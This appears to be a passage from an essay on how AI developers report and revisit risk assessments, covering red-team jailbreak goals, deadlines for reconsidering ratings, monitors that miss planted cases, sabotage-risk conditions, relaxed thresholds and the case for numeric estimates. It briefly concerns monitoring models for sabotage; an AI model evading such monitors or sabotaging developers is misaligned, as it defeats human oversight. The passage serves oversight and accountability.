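Anthropic has set one goal of this kind that outsiders could check. It wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. If the company published how many serious jailbreaks each group had found, readers could see whether it had succeeded, though they would still need to know how many neither group had found.

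### Deciding in advance when to reconsider

Anthropic's current policy requires it to analyse the risks of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. If an internal model is significantly more dangerous, the company has 30 days to do the analysis. These requirements apply to changes in models, but the company generally reports a changed or failed safeguard in its next Risk Report, and these reports come out every three to six months. The classifiers were missing from the contractor platforms until April 2026, but the public didn't learn of the gap until August.

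There is no obvious reason why new information about u should spread more slowly than new information about p or H. A developer could promise to reconsider its rating within 30 days if a monitor misses too many planted cases, or if the developer finds any product running without its classifiers.

A later report can also drop a condition that an earlier one relied on. Anthropic's assessment in the 2025 pilot report depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. The Opus 4.6 report omitted this condition. METR argued that it should be included because the case against sabotage at other developers would be substantially weaker without it.

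thezvi doubts that companies will keep to such conditions when they become inconvenient. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find some way to ignore it. When Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, it explained that the new version better tracked the threat. The explanation may be correct. thezvi accepts that companies must be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones, but he wants the bar to be much higher when a change would affect a decision that is already pending. An independent body that had to approve such changes would make the promise more credible.

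### Should developers publish numbers?

Giving an estimate as a number makes its assumptions easier to see. Because "below 50%" was a number, METR could say exactly what was wrong with it and propose a better one. The phrase "likely to be mitigated" is harder to fault, because it fits a monitor that catches 72 of 100 planted cases and would fit almost as well if the monitor caught 60 or 90.

The case against numbers is that they can look more exact than the evidence allows, and that analysts can adjust them until they get the verdict they want. Small adjustments are enough. If a risk estimate is the product of six factors and somebody lowers each by a fifth, the total falls to

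0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

of its original value. Nobody could call any one of the changes unreasonable, but together they reduce the estimated risk almost fourfold. Analysts can guard against this by choosing the method and the inputs before they see the result, and by asking outsiders to supply some of the values. Words give less protection, because a developer can choose "very low" directly, without having to adjust anything.

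The more serious objection is false precision, where an exact number makes a company seem to have more control than it does. This happened at Anthropic. An early version of its policy required tests to leave a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in a model's scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't support confident predictions of that kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates.

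However, because the policy contained a number, Anthropic could see that it had fallen short. The same review disclosed that the company had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Nobody could have identified either lapse if the policy had promised only a sensible margin and regular testing.

A range avoids much of the false precision. If the evidence supports only a value of u between 0.1 and 0.6, a developer can publish that range. Even a range this wide can be useful. If the break-even value is 0.3, readers can see that the evidence doesn't settle the verdict, which they couldn't learn from the phrase "likely to be mitigated".
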